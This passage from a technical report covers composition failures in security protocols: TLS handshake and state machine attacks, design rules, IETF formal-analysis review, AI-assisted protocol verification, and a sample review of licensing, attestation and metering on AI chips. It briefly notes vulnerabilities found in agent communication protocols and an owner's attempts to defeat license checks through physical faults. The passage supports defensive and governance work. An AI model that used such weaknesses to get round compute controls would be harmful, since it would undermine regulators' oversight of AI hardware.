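2. Alice resumes her connection with Charlie. Charlie resumes the one with Bob, using Alice's nonce, and gives Bob's nonce to Alice. The two handshakes are now identical except for their Finished messages, which depend on the resumption keys. Charlie can compute valid ones for both sides.
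3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires a client certificate. Bob requests one, and Charlie passes the request to Alice.
4. Alice signs a hash of the handshake messages. The hash leaves out the Finished messages, so it is the same on both connections. Charlie forwards the signature, and Bob accepts Charlie as Alice.

The triple handshake attack needed two connections with the same secret. Here the secrets differed, but Alice's signature covered nothing that depended on them.

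In draft 11, the client's signature also covers the Finished message. To repeat the attack, Charlie would have to make two Finished messages match even though they are computed with different keys. Someone had already suggested this change, but according to Cremers and colleagues, the working group did not know that security strictly required it. Without the analysis, the group could have dropped the change as unnecessary.

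The repair changed only a draft, whereas the 2010 renegotiation fix needed new software at both ends of a connection. The analysis took considerable work because Tamarin needed hints from the researchers to find the proofs. *It Takes a Village* (2025) counts 28 drafts of TLS 1.3 and describes a later analysis, of draft 21, that still found behaviour affecting authentication in some implementations.

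### Testing how software combines modes

Developers can still combine the modes of a sound protocol incorrectly. Before version 1.3, the TLS standard listed the order of messages for each mode and left developers to merge these lists into a single state machine.

Beurdouche and colleagues, who discovered FREAK, explain how combining two protocol modes in one client can go wrong. Suppose the client expects message A and then B in one mode, and C and then D in the other. To reuse code, a developer might make the client accept A or C, followed by B or D. The client then also accepts A followed by D, a protocol that nobody designed or analysed. If C carries the server's signature, a client that accepts this sequence has not authenticated the server.

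The researchers tested for such mistakes by taking valid message sequences and either skipping a required message, switching to a message from another mode, or repeating an earlier message. Correct software should reject the altered sequence. In Java's TLS server, 46 of 94 test sequences exposed a bug, while in the client of another library, GnuTLS, none of 83 did.

They found serious flaws in six of eight libraries and turned them into ten practical attacks. One attack let someone impersonate any website to a Java client. The attacker sent the site's certificate, which is public, skipped the key exchange, and ended the handshake with a MAC computed from an empty key. The client then accepted unencrypted data as if it had come securely from the site.

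These were bugs, because TLS requires software to reject unexpected messages. But Beurdouche and colleagues attribute most of them to naive merging of the modes, a task the standard had left to each developer.

They also wrote a new state machine for OpenSSL, in about 500 lines of code, and used software to prove that it allows only valid message orders. The check took 30 minutes, but they first had to write 460 lines of logical specification and 900 lines of helper lemmas. The proof assumes that the rest of OpenSSL does not interfere with the new code. OpenSSL's developers later rewrote their own state machine from scratch, partly because of this work.

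### Five design rules

Each of the five common causes of composition failure suggests a rule for designers:

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bind every report and session to its context | Relayed reports and spliced connections | The identifying value must exist before the device signs, and the receiver must check it |
| Separate keys by purpose | A message for one purpose passing as a message for another | More keys or labels to manage, and changes to every protocol that shares a key |
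| Record and check state explicitly | Messages in the wrong mode or order; keys installed twice | More code, and failed connections with software that deviates from the standard |
| Write down what each part assumes and guarantees | New features that break an assumption their designers did not know about | Designers' time, at the start and after every change |
| Remove features that nobody needs | Leaks and clashes that those features would cause | Lost compatibility, and sometimes a useful function |

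A binding works only if it covers something that differs between any two connections with different parties or keys. In draft 10, Alice's signature covered most of the handshake but not the part that differed.

Separate keys also make proofs easier. Cremers and colleagues added explicit labels to the keys in their SPDM model so that Tamarin could distinguish keys from different modes sooner. But a protocol with separate keys still needs to record state, as the mode-switch attack on SPDM showed.

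Beurdouche and colleagues describe how these rules would together protect one strong set of TLS algorithms, no matter which weak ones a server also supports. The strong set's message sequence must be distinguishable from any other set's, its signing key must be safe to share, and its session keys must be independent of all others. They proved that their state machine meets the first condition and expected TLS 1.3 to meet the other two.

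To avoid breaking legitimate connections, the new state machine first ran alongside the old one and only logged violations. This revealed early mistakes in the new code. Chipmakers could test a stricter license check the same way before letting it stop a chip.

*Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (Sardar, 2026) proposes that anyone writing a substantial TLS extension put their assumptions in writing. They would supply their motivation, a threat model, security goals and a protocol diagram, and list each key, its purpose and who can access it. Sardar would treat any ambiguity in the threat model, goals or diagram as an attack, which makes the extension's writers responsible for vague wording.

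Removing a feature means deleting its code as well as switching it off, as FREAK and DROWN showed. Chip designers have to decide earlier whether to include a feature, because they cannot remove a circuit after manufacture.

### Who reviews the join?

The layers of a licensed AI chip would come from different organisations. DMTF publishes the SPDM standard, the chipmaker writes the firmware, a cloud company runs the host and a regulator would issue licenses. Each layer could pass its own audit without anyone checking how it affects the others. An audit of the whole system can also miss an attack, as Trail of Bits missed the relay attack when it reviewed Meta's attested connections.

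The IETF TLS Working Group's *tls-fatt* describes a panel of specialists, the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT), that advises on whether a change to TLS needs formal analysis. When the group adopts a draft, its chairs decide whether to consult the panel. They would probably consult it about a change to authentication or key derivation, but not about a change to the format of a log file. The panel usually has a month to reply, and it can recommend anything from no analysis to a new computer-checked model. It can also review the finished analysis before the group approves the draft.

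This is not a requirement, because the group is "not obligated to follow the FATT recommendation" and can proceed if the panel is late. The panel does not have to do the analysis it recommends. The IETF TLS Working Group's slides, *TLS FATT*, list how to get the analysis done as still under discussion.

The IETF's SEAT group is writing a standard that combines attestation with TLS, and its charter sets rules for how the two are joined and reviewed. The group may not change TLS's existing messages or key derivation. It must engage researchers on formal analysis while it writes the standard, and work closely with the IETF groups responsible for TLS and attestation. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes SEAT as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. A later draft, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues,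 2026), defines common terms for TLS and attestation and describes in general how to bind attestation evidence to a connection.

But a charter does not guarantee a review. Sardar warns that SEAT has no equivalent of FATT, so it could approve changes to TLS that the TLS group would have sent to FATT. Sardar argues that one SEAT draft already breaches the charter by changing key derivation. Sardar has a stake in that dispute, but the two groups' review processes differ whichever draft is better. Sardar and colleagues report similar problems in an attestation draft from a third IETF group, LAKE.

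No regulator yet relies on licensed chips, so nobody has had to decide who reviews their joins. A regulator could name one organisation to review each join, and rely on a chip only after that organisation has seen the designs on both sides of the join.

### AI-assisted analysis

Few people can do this kind of analysis, and AI may reduce the expert work it takes. In *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose Tamarin's next proof step. The network learned from its own successful attempts. Tamarin checks every finished proof, so a poor choice by the network wastes time but cannot make an invalid proof pass.

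The researchers compared the trained system with Tamarin's standard search and with search rules specialists had written for each protocol. The 5G AKA protocol authenticates phones to 5G networks.

| Protocol | Properties to prove | Standard search | Trained system | Specialists' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPA2 | 85 | 43 | 73 | 75 |
| 5G AKA | 13 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| SPDM | 49 | 43 | 37 | 48 |

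The specialists' rules had taken person-months to develop. The trained system needed between 4.5 and 20 hours for the most complex protocols.

The system proved fewer SPDM properties overall than the standard search, but the results differed between two kinds of property. It proved 30 of the 31 properties that must hold in every run, such as the secrecy of a key, compared with 28 for the standard search. It proved only 7 of the 18 that require finding one run in which something happens, compared with 15. An attack is also a single run, so the system may be better at proving a design secure than at finding its flaws.

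People still had to write the models and helper lemmas. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to produce models from plain-language descriptions. One agent writes the protocol's rules, a second writes the security properties, and a third uses Tamarin's results to decide what needs fixing. On 10 protocols and 139 altered versions, MASTA scored higher on average than the coding agents Codex, with GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, with Opus 4.7, even though it used a weaker language model. Newer versions of both GPT and Opus have since been released.

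A mistake in a generated model can make the protocol look secure. If the mistake stops the protocol from running at all, no secret can leak, so every secrecy property holds. Xiao and colleagues therefore use Tamarin to check, after adding each new rule, that an honest run can still finish.

*Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) argues that generating Tamarin code directly from prose "remains unreliable". It proposes first writing an intermediate description that records where each value comes from and which secrets an attacker might obtain. People review this description, and software then generates the model from it. This approach would suit joins, where the most important assumptions are often missing from the original documents.

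AI-assisted analysis has also found new flaws. *A2ABreak* (2026) examines A2A, a protocol for communication between AI agents. It used a language model to turn the specification into state machines and search them for attacks, with people checking the results between stages. It found eleven vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit even if all the software followed the specification. *AgentRFC* (2026) goes further by checking, as a separate property, whether agent protocols remain safe when combined.

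None of this work covers a chip with licensing or metering. AI tools would also need firmware and design documentation, and chipmakers keep much of it private.

### A sample review

Suppose a chip has firmware licensing, attestation and a meter. A device key signs its attestation reports and meter readings, as well as its requests for new licenses. The regulator renews a license after checking a report. A reviewer would list everything that these mechanisms share or take from one another, then put a question to each join:

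| Join | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| One device key signs reports, readings and license requests | Could a receiver mistake one kind of message for another? | A list of everything the key can sign; tests of each message against each receiver |
| The regulator relies on a report when it grants a license | Does every event that can change the firmware also end the license? | A table of resets, sleep modes and updates, with hardware tests of each |
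| The license relies on the meter | Do both use the same units, and what happens after a power failure? | Measurements from many unaltered chips; records from interrupted runs |
| A reading supports a claim about a training run | Does it identify the chip, the run and the period? | The message format; tests with repeated, missing and swapped readings |
| The report travels over a connection | Could a report from another chip pass? | A proof that covers relays and states which keys must stay secret; a test with two chips |
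| The meter observes a customer's work | What could someone learn from the readings? | Leakage tests at the level of detail that the chip releases |
| Licenses and updates depend on each other | Can the chip reach a state where it can neither renew nor update? | A search of all states in a model; a test with an expired license and old firmware |

A short set of tests covers the first row completely. Three kinds of message and three receivers make nine combinations. Each receiver should accept its own kind and reject the other two, so the reviewer expects three acceptances and six rejections. If the chipmaker adds location checks under the same key, the total rises to 16 combinations, with 12 expected rejections.

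For the second and last rows, the reviewer can adapt the tests Beurdouche and colleagues used on TLS. A normal renewal consists of a challenge, a report and a license. The regulator's software should refuse to issue an ordinary license without a report. The chip should reject a license it has already used and never treat an update-only license as an ordinary one.

A proof can cover every possible order of messages in the design, but the product may not match the design. A test examines the product itself, but only with the messages the tester tried. If neither is available for a join, the reviewer should record the join as unresolved so that the regulator can decide whether to rely on it.

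### Leaks, faults and later updates

The review covers only the joins that someone lists. The table has a sixth row because researchers have already extracted secrets through performance counters. A leak through a channel that nobody has thought of would have no row, and a proof would not cover it either.

Physical faults are hard to cover for a similar reason. A license check may pass every test within the normal voltage and temperature ranges and still fail outside them. Reviewers can test outside those ranges too, but an owner who wants to defeat the check may have years to experiment on the same chip.

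A review also applies only to the versions the reviewer examined. Beurdouche and colleagues found that their formal specification helped catch errors when they added features to the state machine, so the checks are worth repeating for every release. The proofs need maintenance too. Cosler and colleagues could not reproduce some published results with the current version of Tamarin.

Urgent updates leave little time to review how mechanisms interact. A computer may need only hours to rerun existing proofs, as with SPDM, so a chipmaker could rerun them before releasing a security fix. But if the fix changes how two mechanisms interact, someone must first update the model by hand, which can take much longer.
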